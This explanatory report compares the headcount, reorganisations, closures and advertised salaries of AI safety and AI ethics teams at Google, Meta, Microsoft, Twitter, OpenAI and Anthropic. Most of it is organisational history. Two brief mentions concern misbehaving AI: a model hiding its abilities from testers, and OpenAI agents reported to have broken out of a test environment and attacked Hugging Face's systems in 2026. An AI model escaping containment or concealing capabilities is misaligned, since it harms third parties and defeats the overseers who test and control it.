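# Unequal status and resources of AI safety and AI ethics staff within the same company

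## Who are the safety staff and the ethics staff, and how do we know about them?

Several technology companies employ two groups who work on harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Safety staff study how humans could lose control of advanced AI, how to make AI models act as people intend, and how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Ethics staff study fairness, privacy, human rights and the effects of AI on users and society, often under the label "responsible AI". Google, Microsoft and Meta are large, older companies with many products besides AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, mainly build and sell AI models.

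The record partly supports a common account of these companies, in which safety teams gained staff, money and influence with executives after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while ethics teams lost all three. But OpenAI closed its best-known safety team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. To check the account, we first have to decide who belongs to which group, and team names are a poor guide to that.

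### Two kinds of work

The simplest way to tell the groups apart is by the harms they study. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He defines AI safety as concerned with what happens once AI systems can rival humanity for control, with human extinction as the worst case. AI ethics concerns harms from the technology people already use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. Häggström is a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, but ethics researchers would probably accept the division as roughly right. Safety staff in companies do somewhat more than his definition implies, because they also test whether a model could help a person build a weapon.

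A typical task for ethics staff is fairness testing, which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) defines as checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and the model approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. One common measure, disparate impact, compares the two approval rates. Here, women get loans at 70% of the men's rate (42/60). Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. If 50 of the men and 35 of the women would repay, and the model approves all of them, the two groups are treated identically on that measure. The same model can pass one test and fail the other, so somebody has to choose between them and decide how large a gap is acceptable. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*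 (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), one ethics worker said that engineers would ask him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research offered a clear answer.

Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities. In a test for biological risk, they ask a new model questions ranging from textbook facts to practical laboratory problems. Specialists then judge whether the answers would help a malicious user more than a search engine would. A bad result is a reason to add safeguards before release. Other safety staff look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities or aims from its testers. Häggström describes this possibility as a growing obstacle to all such testing.

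More is known about the training of ethics staff than of safety staff. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and 24 had graduate degrees, in subjects ranging from computer science to the humanities. The interviewees' job titles included "Researcher", "Engineer" and "Program Manager", none of which mentions ethics. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work in industry, found more specialised titles in recent years, such as AI ethics specialist, responsible AI data scientist and policy analyst. Safety staff more often come from machine learning, mathematics or physics and hold titles like "research scientist" or "research engineer", but this is a general impression, not a finding from comparable interviews. Some came from other fields, such as Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, who took a year's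 leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström recounts that only months earlier, Aaronson had believed "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing.

### Why team names mislead

Aaronson's mistake was easy to make, and the way companies use the labels has made it easier. In 2026 Google had an "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people, whose name suggests ethics staff. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and also studied how people interact with chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. The first task is safety work and the second is ethics work. When Google decided to move the team into its policy division that August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into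 global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) called it a safety team in the headline and a responsibility team in the opening sentence. A count of staff based on team labels could therefore include these 90 or so people in either group.

Reorganisations explain some of this. In April 2024 Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its most advanced models. It had already moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of its products, where it was spending more on testing AI. People who had worked under an ethics label therefore ended up either in the same laboratory as the model builders or in a department with "safety" in its name.

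The subject matter also overlaps. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2023 programme for tracking dangerous capabilities had persuasion as one of its four main categories, and a persuasive model worries both those who fear manipulation by a rogue AI and those who fear political disinformation. Academic usage doesn't separate the two fields clearly either. Deng and colleagues searched for "safety" alongside "fairness" and "biases" when they gathered their studies of responsible AI, so they treat safety as one branch of the ethics staff's field.

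The older distinction between safety and ethics, based on whether a problem is long-term or near-term, no longer works well. Häggström proposed dropping it in 2024 because many experts by then expected the critical developments within years. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Safety staff could then study loss of control, which had been classed as a long-term problem, in a report of an actual incident.

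Individuals can also span safety and ethics. Turner researched alignment, the core of safety work, but he explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he resigned in 2026 over broken promises on AI ethics and a contract with the Pentagon. Sorting people by their daily work is the sounder method. We have to count teams that do both kinds of work, like Google's, as mixed, even though this makes the totals less accurate.

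### From AI principles to the dismissals at Google

Ethics staff became a recognisable group at the large companies in about 2018. Deng and colleagues begin their review in that year because that is when most technology companies took up responsible AI in earnest. Public anger was one cause. Ali and colleagues point to the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, and to the hearings at which the US Congress questioned technology executives. Companies responded by publishing principles for AI and hiring people to apply them, as *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) also describes. They hired social scientists to do research and engineers to build tools that measure bias. Critics soon accused the companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their interest in fair AI to protect their reputations.

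The early work was improvised. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed from this period, developers found biases by accident or started checks after casual conversations at work, and some were responsible for responding to public scandals but not for looking for harm beforehand. By 2020, researchers were asking whether company structure was the obstacle. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who did responsible AI work and identified which arrangements helped or hindered them.

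Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in late 2020 still influences most accounts of ethics work in industry. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for showing that facial recognition worked better on white faces than on Black ones. She was about to publish a paper criticizing large language models (the technology behind today's chatbots), including one of Google's. Executives told her to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, a summary that the education company DeepLearning.AI published in early 2021, Gebru replied with conditions for staying, and her managers treated this as an ultimatum and told her that they accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never offered to resign and that Google fired her. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting her.

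In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. On February 18 it put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI that would oversee the Ethical AI team and coordinate fairness research across ten teams. Nico Grant and Dina Bass of Bloomberg, in a story that Fortune carried, reported that Croak would answer to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, and that the manager who had dismissed Gebru would no longer oversee the researchers. Croak said there was conflict within the field and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" On February 19 Google dismissed Mitchell, whom it had been investigating for allegedly copying documents about Gebru's departure to a personal computer. Dean apologised to staff that day for how the company had handled Gebru's exit. Later that year Google promised to double its ethics staff.

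Many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed pointed to Gebru's departure as a sign of how risky the work is for people from marginalised backgrounds. Both dismissals also predate ChatGPT, so ethics staff at Google were in trouble before any boom in safety hiring could have taken resources from them. The simplest version of the common account doesn't easily explain this.

### Four things to compare

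A claim that one group had higher standing is hard to test without specifying what to compare. Headcount, pay, compute and access to leaders are four resources that can be compared.

A team's headcount is most useful when compared with the number of people building AI at the same company. An ethics team that grows from 50 to 60 while the number of developers doubles has become smaller relative to them. But figures tend to become public when a company announces a team or breaks one up, so matching counts of safety and ethics staff on the same date are scarce.

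Pay consists of salary, bonus and shares. Job advertisements often give a salary range but leave out the value of shares, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary. A fair comparison would also match people by occupation and rank, because ethics teams employ more social scientists and policy specialists, while safety teams employ more machine-learning researchers, whom AI companies compete to hire. Without matching, a pay difference between professions will look like a difference in how much the company values safety and ethics.

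Compute is the processor time a team may use to train, run and test models. It can be measured in processor-hours or as a share of the company's total, and the amount delivered may differ from the amount promised. Need also matters, because a team that trains experimental models cannot start without compute, while one that interviews chatbot users can do good work with almost none.

The reporting line, the chain of managers between a team and the chief executive, is a crude measure of the team's access to leaders. At Google in early 2021 that chain included at least Croak and Dean. But a short chain is of little use to a team without authority, meaning the power to delay, change or stop a product. Researchers can also ask the people a team is supposed to influence whether they have heard of it. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied,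 and one of them had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny and far from random, but the test takes little effort, and others could repeat it on a larger scale and ask about safety teams too.

### Where the evidence comes from

Companies seldom publish any of this, so most of what outsiders know reached them through journalists, former employees and academics.

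Leaked emails and recordings preserve what people said at the time, before they could revise their accounts. But whoever leaked a message chose it and withheld others, usually because it was alarming. The Wall Street Journal's account of Google's responsibility team drew on an internal email and message-board discussions. We can learn from these that some members were worried, but little about what share of the 90 they were, because people who are content with a reorganisation don't usually post about it.

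Anonymous staff can explain what a document leaves out, but readers cannot check their rank or motives. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* summarises one example, a January 2024 report on RESIN, the Google team that reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. Four people familiar with the changes said the team had lost its leader and faced restructuring. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Four sources are a lot for a small team, and their account of what happened is probably accurate. Whether the change weakened the work is a matter of judgement, and both the sources and Google had an interest in how it was judged.

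Company statements are useful for establishing which team moved where, since a firm is unlikely to get that wrong. They are much less useful for judging whether the move did any good. Google presented its 2024 transfers as bringing "clearer responsibility and accountability", but a company would be unlikely to announce that a reorganization had made either less clear.

Public resignations are signed, which makes them easier to check than anonymous quotes, but they come from people with a case to make. Turner wrote after fighting his employer's Pentagon deal and losing, while colleagues who thought the deal acceptable had no reason to publish an essay about staying. Non-disclosure agreements also forbid many current employees to discuss company business. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, researchers at Google want to be free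 to talk openly about the dangers of AI. Until they are, most of the testimony will come from people who have left, and any count of grievances will be too high.

Interview studies get round some of this by promising anonymity. Even so, Ali and colleagues had to contact more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews. Many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers, and four of those who took part would not let the interviewer record them. The refusals could bias the results either way, since the people with the worst stories may have been too frightened to talk, or those with a grievance may have been the keenest. The researchers also changed the names of the companies, so nobody can use the study to compare Google with Meta. Some of the research was written by company employees. One of the four people who wrote *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at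 Google, and five of the nine who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft. That may have helped them understand the work, but it is also a reason to be more careful about accepting favourable findings about those firms.

The interview literature has a larger gap on the question of unequal status. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This is good evidence that ethics staff had fewer resources than product teams, but it doesn't show whether they had fewer than safety staff, who may also have been short of resources. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where safety staff are most prominent, among the places that researchers have yet to examine properly. Few sources of any kind compare the two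 groups directly, so most comparisons have to combine separate reports on each, often from different years and with different biases.

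## Did safety teams grow while ethics teams shrank?

At some companies they did. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed ethics teams or laid off nearly everyone in them. Google DeepMind's main safety team almost doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, then two other teams with related work, and may have closed a fourth in the summer of 2026. Outsiders don't know the size of most of these teams, so many confident statements about their growth or decline are guesses.

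Headlines use words like "axed" and "disbanded" for three different events, which often happen separately. A company can lay people off, close a team with its own manager and remit, or move people to other teams, where they may or may not continue the same work. When OpenAI closed a team of seven in early 2026, it moved all seven to other jobs. Someone who moves still counts as safety or ethics staff if their daily work stays the same. But the closure probably affects headcount later, because when that person quits, no safety or ethics manager has a vacancy to fill.

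### Google's promise to double its ethics staff

In May 2021, less than three months after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Marian Croak told a Wall Street Journal event that the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and raise the group's operating budget. According to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?*, she gave no timeline, and a Google representative had no further details on funding.

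The target implies a starting point of about 100 people, presumably the whole division under Croak and not just the Ethical AI team. Google had recently formed the division by combining several groups. The company's representative said there were ten, while Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, later said five or six, so even insiders differed on what the division included.

By the time Google made this promise, staff had resigned after the two dismissals, job candidates had turned down interviews, and a leading AI ethics conference had suspended Google's sponsorship. The day before Croak spoke, three groups that promote diversity in AI research said they would no longer take Google's money. One member of the ethics team wrote on Twitter that the plan was news to her. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and helped organise the 2018 staff walkout at Google, pointed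 out that the company was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated". She expected Google to hire people who would accept the title of ethics researcher without asking awkward questions. If she was right, the team could grow and still produce less independent criticism. Dylan Baker, an engineer on the ethics team, called the extra posts "nothing but posturing" as long as executives could block or fire anyone they found threatening.

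When the same outlet asked about the doubling a year later, Google declined to give a timeline or figures for staff and funding. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened." Croak replied that Google was still growing its responsible AI teams and its investment in them.

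Both statements could be true, since a division can grow without doubling. Hanna had also left in February 2022, only nine months into a multi-year plan, and may not have seen hiring across the whole division. But Google had a strong incentive to publish a good number if it had one, so the division had most likely grown modestly at best.

Former members also doubted that more staff would have changed much. Hanna said the division's remit had not widened, and she called the approval process for research papers arduous and arbitrary, with the outcome depending on which reviewer a paper got. Baker, who had left with her for a research institute that Gebru founded, said that more money and people had not changed the balance of power: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could." Doshi disagreed about the value of the reorganisation, saying it had given the work more structure, leadership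 and visibility at the top of the company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer still in the division, thought Google was heading in the right direction, although he said that ethics staff had to persuade most product teams to work with them.

Google does not appear to have announced that it reached 200, and whether it did would now be hard to check. By 2022 it had moved its accessibility team out of the division, which would have lowered the count without any job losses. After further transfers of its responsible AI teams by April 2024, the unit that was supposed to double no longer existed in the same form. The slow start and the two dismissals both came before ChatGPT.

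### Layoffs and closures at Meta and Twitter

Meta's Responsible Innovation team, one of the few closed ethics teams whose size is known, had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 to find potential harms to society in what the company was building. The team consulted privacy specialists, users and academics about new products and updates. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) recounts a September 2022 Wall Street Journal report that Meta had disbanded the team.

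A Meta representative said most of the team's members would move to other roles, but that the company did not guarantee everyone a job. If "most" is accurate, fewer than a dozen people lost their jobs, and possibly none did. It is therefore fair to say that the team was "axed", but not that its members were. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims, but that is difficult to test once nobody works on them as their main job.

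The timing of the closure suggests a financial motive. In July 2022 Meta had reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January. The closure also came two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the team worked on harm from social media products generally, only some of which involved AI. The closure is part of the history of ethics staff, but it is weak evidence that executives were starting to prefer safety staff.

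Twitter's cuts that November went further. Elon Musk had just bought the company and laid off about half its workforce, including nearly everyone on the machine-learning ethics team. That team had studied whether Twitter's algorithms amplified some political views more than others and whether its photo-cropping tool was biased. It lost a larger share of its staff than the company as a whole. But Twitter was not building frontier models and had no comparable safety team, so the ethics team's resources cannot have gone to one.

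Meta's second closure, in November 2023, is the one most often cited in support of the common account, because by then the company was investing heavily in generative AI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* describes all three kinds of event happening to one team. Meta laid off some members of the Responsible AI team earlier in the year. It then disbanded the team, moving some of the remaining members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. That same week, Meta had shown new tools for generating images and video.

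The size of this team doesn't seem to be public, so we can't tell what share of its members lost their jobs in the layoffs earlier in 2023. We also don't know how many of the people who moved kept doing ethics work. An engineer who used to test models for bias could do the same job in the generative AI group, perhaps with more effect, or could work on making image generation faster instead. Microsoft's decision is easier to classify because it laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023, as TechTarget noted.

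### Growth at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The best figures on safety staff come from Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google's main group working on technical ways to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing human extinction or something close to it. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which comes to 90% in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). A reader who asked for the actual size was told that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Those figures imply that the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and had added about 14 to 24 since then.

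Google DeepMind's safety team still grew fast for the industry. An analysis of hiring data published by Fortune (2026) found that research and engineering hiring across the AI sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. The team did not provide the figures needed to tell whether it also grew faster than the rest of Google DeepMind.

The count of 30 to 50 leaves out many people whom an outsider might call safety staff. Google DeepMind had a separate Gemini Safety group that trained the company's current models to behave safely, and others worked on present-day harms and on making models resistant to attack. The wider safety organisation also included a group studying how models could respect different values and viewpoints, which is close to ethics work. Counting them all would make the total much larger, but it would no longer measure the kind of safety work the common account is about.

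The team has published plenty about its research since August 2024, but apparently no new headcount figure. It was recruiting in early 2025, when it said its biggest shortage by far was people. According to Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed the team's leader, Rohin Shah, in December 2025, Google DeepMind was then hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, although it had some open roles. By July 2026 the team was advertising again, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) invited applications in every area of its work, mainly for San Francisco and London.

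The safety work had clearly expanded. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their own team had done most of the work on Frontier Safety, which covers tests for severe risks and plans for dealing with them, in 2024. Two years later, the work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". The safety team had also started a new area, Deep Alignment, in which its researchers work with the people who build Gemini to improve the behaviour of current models. All this probably did not happen with fewer staff. But part of the growth is outside the team, so even an up-to-date headcount for the team would not include it.

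Anthropic is widely thought to employ a lot of safety staff, but it seems never to have published how many work on alignment. It says its alignment team trains Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests how they behave, and designs the character they present to users. The count of 30 to 50 at Google DeepMind mostly leaves out people who train current models to be helpful, honest and harmless. So if Anthropic published a number, it would probably look large next to Google's partly because it would cover more kinds of work.

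The closest thing to an estimate comes from Shah, who works at a competitor, Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he guessed that Anthropic's safety team was "substantially larger" than his own, and that OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as Google DeepMind's until people started to leave. Shah knows the field well, so the ranking is probably right. But he was arguing that his team produced more research per person than its rivals, and a larger Anthropic team strengthened that argument. His estimate also covers only one moment, so we can't use it to tell how quickly Anthropic's safety staff grew, or whether it grew faster than the staff building its models.

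### Did OpenAI's safety staff shrink?

OpenAI is the best evidence against the common account. By August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there, according to a former employee's count in Fortune (2024). OpenAI's total staff rose from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. The count of 16 excludes new hires, but OpenAI would have had to hire many safety staff to keep their share of the company from falling.

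In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure as he resigned. A group of economists on the team moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage said the others would go to various teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify which. He did not say how many people were affected, and there seems to be no public figure.

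Brundage was also arranging to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team led by Joshua Achiam that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team after less than a year and a half and transferred its seven employees, with Achiam becoming "chief futurist". The company confirmed the transfers to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, and described the change as routine reorganisation. Any AGI Readiness projects that Mission Alignment had taken over therefore lost their team for a second time.

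Whether Mission Alignment was a safety team is debatable. Platformer described its purpose as promoting the company's mission, which sounds closer to policy or internal communication than to research on controlling AI. OpenAI had described the team's work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like alignment research. The team had only seven people, so counting it as a safety team hardly changes the company's total.

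OpenAI's Preparedness team judged whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. The report drew a lot of attention because it came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

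An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this denial to its article on 18 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

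In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks, and neither account mentions layoffs. The Next Web also found that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, was staying to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The accounts disagree on whether people working under separate risk leaders are still a team. OpenAI's statement does not mention a new head of Preparedness, which supports the Financial Times's account, but the risk leaders share a boss, which supports OpenAI's. Who is right may not matter much for headcount, because there appears to be no public figure for the team's size before or after the change.

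It would also be inconsistent to count spreading safety work across teams as growth at one company and decline at another. Google spread its work on severe risks across many teams too, and Shah and Farquhar present that as expansion. But Google DeepMind kept a central safety team and was recruiting for it, while OpenAI moved the person who had run Preparedness to a narrower subject. OpenAI's change therefore looks worse than Google's, though not as bad as "disbanded" suggests.

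Several safety leaders left OpenAI around the same time. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, departed. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The Axios article also cites a Wired report that the company's alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Achiam had also left.

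None of this proves that OpenAI had fewer safety staff in 2026 than in 2024. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its safety staff numbers. The total could have risen even as teams closed and leaders left, and Wiblin's comparison suggests that OpenAI was recruiting faster than Google DeepMind in late 2025. But according to the analysis in Fortune's 2026 article, OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by roughly 97% a year. At that rate, a group of 16 safety staff in August 2024 would have needed to reach about 62 two years later to keep the same share (16 × 1.97²).

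### The new demand for ethicists

Ethics hiring also continued. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported in August 2026 that AI developers had expanded their hiring of ethicists and philosophers to deal with hard questions about increasingly powerful and humanlike systems. A month earlier, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) had described a growing number of AI laboratories doing the same. Reports from two news organisations are reasonable evidence that the trend exists, but little evidence of its size. A few hires at each company could have prompted both stories, and would not come close to replacing the two dozen people on Meta's Responsible Innovation team.

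The newcomers also seem to do different work from the people who left. OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, whom it had not replaced by August 2026, worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. The older ethics teams spent more time on fairness, privacy and the effects of social media. A philosopher who helps decide what character a model should have is even harder to classify. Anthropic counts the design of Claude's character as alignment work, so such a hire could count as growth in safety there but growth in ethics at another company.

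### The figures company by company

The table covers the teams for which a date and at least some detail are public. A dash means there is no known report of such an event for that team at that time.

| Company and date | Team | Size | Layoffs | Transfers | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2021 | AI ethics research division (ethics) | About 100, with a target of 200 | – | – | – |
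| Google, mid-2022 | Same division (ethics) | No figure; Google declined to give one | – | Accessibility team moved out | – |
| Google DeepMind, August 2024 | AGI Safety and Alignment (safety) | 30 to 50, up 90% since the start of 2023 | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Same team (safety) | No figure; recruiting | – | Some work now in other teams | – |
| Google, August 2026 | AI responsibility team (mixed) | About 90 | – | Whole team, to the policy division | – |
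| Meta, September 2022 | Responsible Innovation (ethics) | About 24 | Fewer than 12, if any | Most | Yes |
| Meta, November 2023 | Responsible AI (ethics) | No figure | Some, earlier in 2023 | The rest | Yes |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Machine-learning ethics (ethics) | No figure here; nearly all lost their jobs | Nearly all | – | In effect |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Ethics and society (ethics) | No figure here; all lost their jobs | All | – | Yes |
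| OpenAI, October 2024 | AGI Readiness (safety) | No figure | – | Everyone who stayed | Yes |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Mission Alignment (safety, arguably) | 7 | – | All | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Preparedness (safety) | No figure | – | Work divided by type of risk | Disputed |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Safety staff as a whole (safety) | No official figure; a rival guessed "substantially larger" than Google DeepMind's | – | – | – |

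Google is the only company here with a headcount for each group. Even after nearly doubling, its safety team in 2024 was at most about half the size of its ethics division in 2021. The two counts are three years apart and define the groups differently, so the exact ratio means little. But the safety team grew rapidly from a very low base, and there is no evidence that it ever outnumbered the company's ethics staff. The total number of ethics staff after 2021 is unknown, although Google repeatedly moved them around and split up RESIN.

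Meta and Microsoft both closed ethics teams, but neither seems to have published safety headcounts that would show whether its safety staff grew. OpenAI did nearly the opposite of growing safety and shrinking ethics, since the teams it closed were mostly safety teams and it had hardly any dedicated ethics staff to cut. Anthropic's safety staff must have grown, because the company didn't exist before 2021, but nobody outside can tell whether it grew as fast as the rest of the company.

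Every team in the table that lost people to layoffs was an ethics team, while OpenAI's safety staff were moved to other jobs or resigned. This difference may reflect the companies' circumstances rather than a preference for safety staff. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft were all cutting jobs across the company in 2022 and 2023, whereas OpenAI was nearly doubling its technical staff every year and had many other jobs to offer. Google, which was in a stronger financial position than Twitter or Meta, also moved most of its ethics staff to other jobs. A fairer test would compare both groups at one company during the same round of layoffs, but those numbers are not public.

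## Were the two groups paid and promoted differently?

No published study appears to compare the pay of safety and ethics staff within the same company. The best substitute is job advertisements, and those from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that by 2026 researchers in the two groups could expect similar salaries, although a year earlier Anthropic had advertised a much higher maximum salary for alignment researchers. The evidence on promotion is older and covers only ethics staff, many of whom did ethics work on top of another job or struggled to get credit for it.

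Anthropic and OpenAI pay very well and never had large ethics teams of the older kind, so their salaries are a poor guide to what Google, Microsoft or Meta paid.

### Salaries for researchers

In March 2025 Anthropic advertised a job on its Alignment Science team, which runs experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models, at $280,000 to $625,000. That spring it also advertised a job as *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, studying how AI affects the economy, education and people's wellbeing, at $280,000 to $425,000. The midpoint of the alignment range was $452,500, which was $100,000, or 28%, higher than the societal impacts midpoint of $352,500.

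The midpoint of a salary range is not an average salary. The two ranges had the same minimum, so the gap came entirely from their maximums and would have mattered most to senior candidates. Seniority probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A listing for the alignment job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist*, was for mid-level and senior people, but the societal-impacts job also called for someone who had led research projects through to publication.

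By spring 2026 the gap had disappeared. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 for both *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts*. The range for another ethics job, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), went up to $850,000. That job was open to both junior and senior researchers, which may explain the wide range, so the higher maximum doesn't show that Anthropic had begun to pay ethics researchers more than safety researchers.

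Anthropic also changed the requirements for the societal-impacts job. In 2025 it asked for expertise in a field such as economics, health or education, along with strong technical skills. In 2026 it asked for a background in machine learning, data science or a similar technical field, and experience of societal-impacts research was welcome but optional. Anthropic may therefore have closed the gap partly by looking for the same kind of person for both teams, which would not help a sociologist with little experience of machine learning.

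Advertised pay for the same job can also vary widely. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement, online in January 2026, gave a range of only $315,000 to $340,000. Its midpoint was $125,000 below that of the March 2025 version and $97,500 below that of the March 2026 version. Anthropic was probably hiring at different levels, since it is unlikely to have revalued alignment research so sharply. The 2025 comparison is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic favoured safety staff, because a $100,000 gap between two advertisements is within this variation.

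OpenAI's salaries were similar across the two fields too. In April 2026, it offered $295,000 to $445,000 in two job postings, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* (2026). According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), it offered the same range that July for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The only sign of higher pay for core safety work is that OpenAI advertised up to $500,000 for an alignment researcher, 12% above the other maximums.

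A job called "Safety & Privacy" is at best a mix of safety and ethics work, even though privacy is a traditional subject for ethics staff. It was in OpenAI's Safety Systems department, as was *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, which covered public input into models' values and the effects of treating AI as human. People doing ethics research in a safety department probably benefit from that department's pay scale. If so, we can't infer from similar salaries at OpenAI how a separate ethics team would have fared.

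### Policy jobs and the effect of occupation

Policy staff write the rules for what a model may do and help test whether it follows them. In March 2026, the better-paid of two such jobs at Anthropic was on the ethics side. The *Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion* job, which dealt with election interference and fraud, offered up to $330,000 and called for five years' experience but no doctorate. The *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* job offered $245,000 to $285,000 and called for a doctorate and at least five to eight years' experience. One might have expected the weapons specialist to earn more, since Axios described AI companies as looking for people with real-world knowledge of biology or explosives.

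Choosing a different advertisement for the comparison reverses the result. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager* (2025), a September listing for a User Well-being role, offered $190,000 to $220,000 for writing policies on mental health and on chatbots that flatter their users. The chemical weapons job's midpoint salary was 29% higher than this job's but 8% lower than the persuasion job's. The well-being job was advertised six months earlier and may have been more junior, so the persuasion job is the better match.

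Pay ranges for OpenAI's policy jobs also overlapped. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advertisement listed $207,000 to $295,000 for a senior job on chemical and biological risks, and its *Product Policy* advertisement listed $261,000 to $290,000 for a child safety job. The maximums were almost the same, but the child safety job had a minimum $54,000 higher. The two advertisements may date from different years.

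| Employer and type of job | Safety job | Ethics or mixed job |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research, spring 2025 | $280,000–$625,000 | $280,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic, research, spring 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, policy, March 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | $245,000–$330,000 |
| OpenAI, research, April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, policy | $207,000–$295,000 | $261,000–$290,000 |

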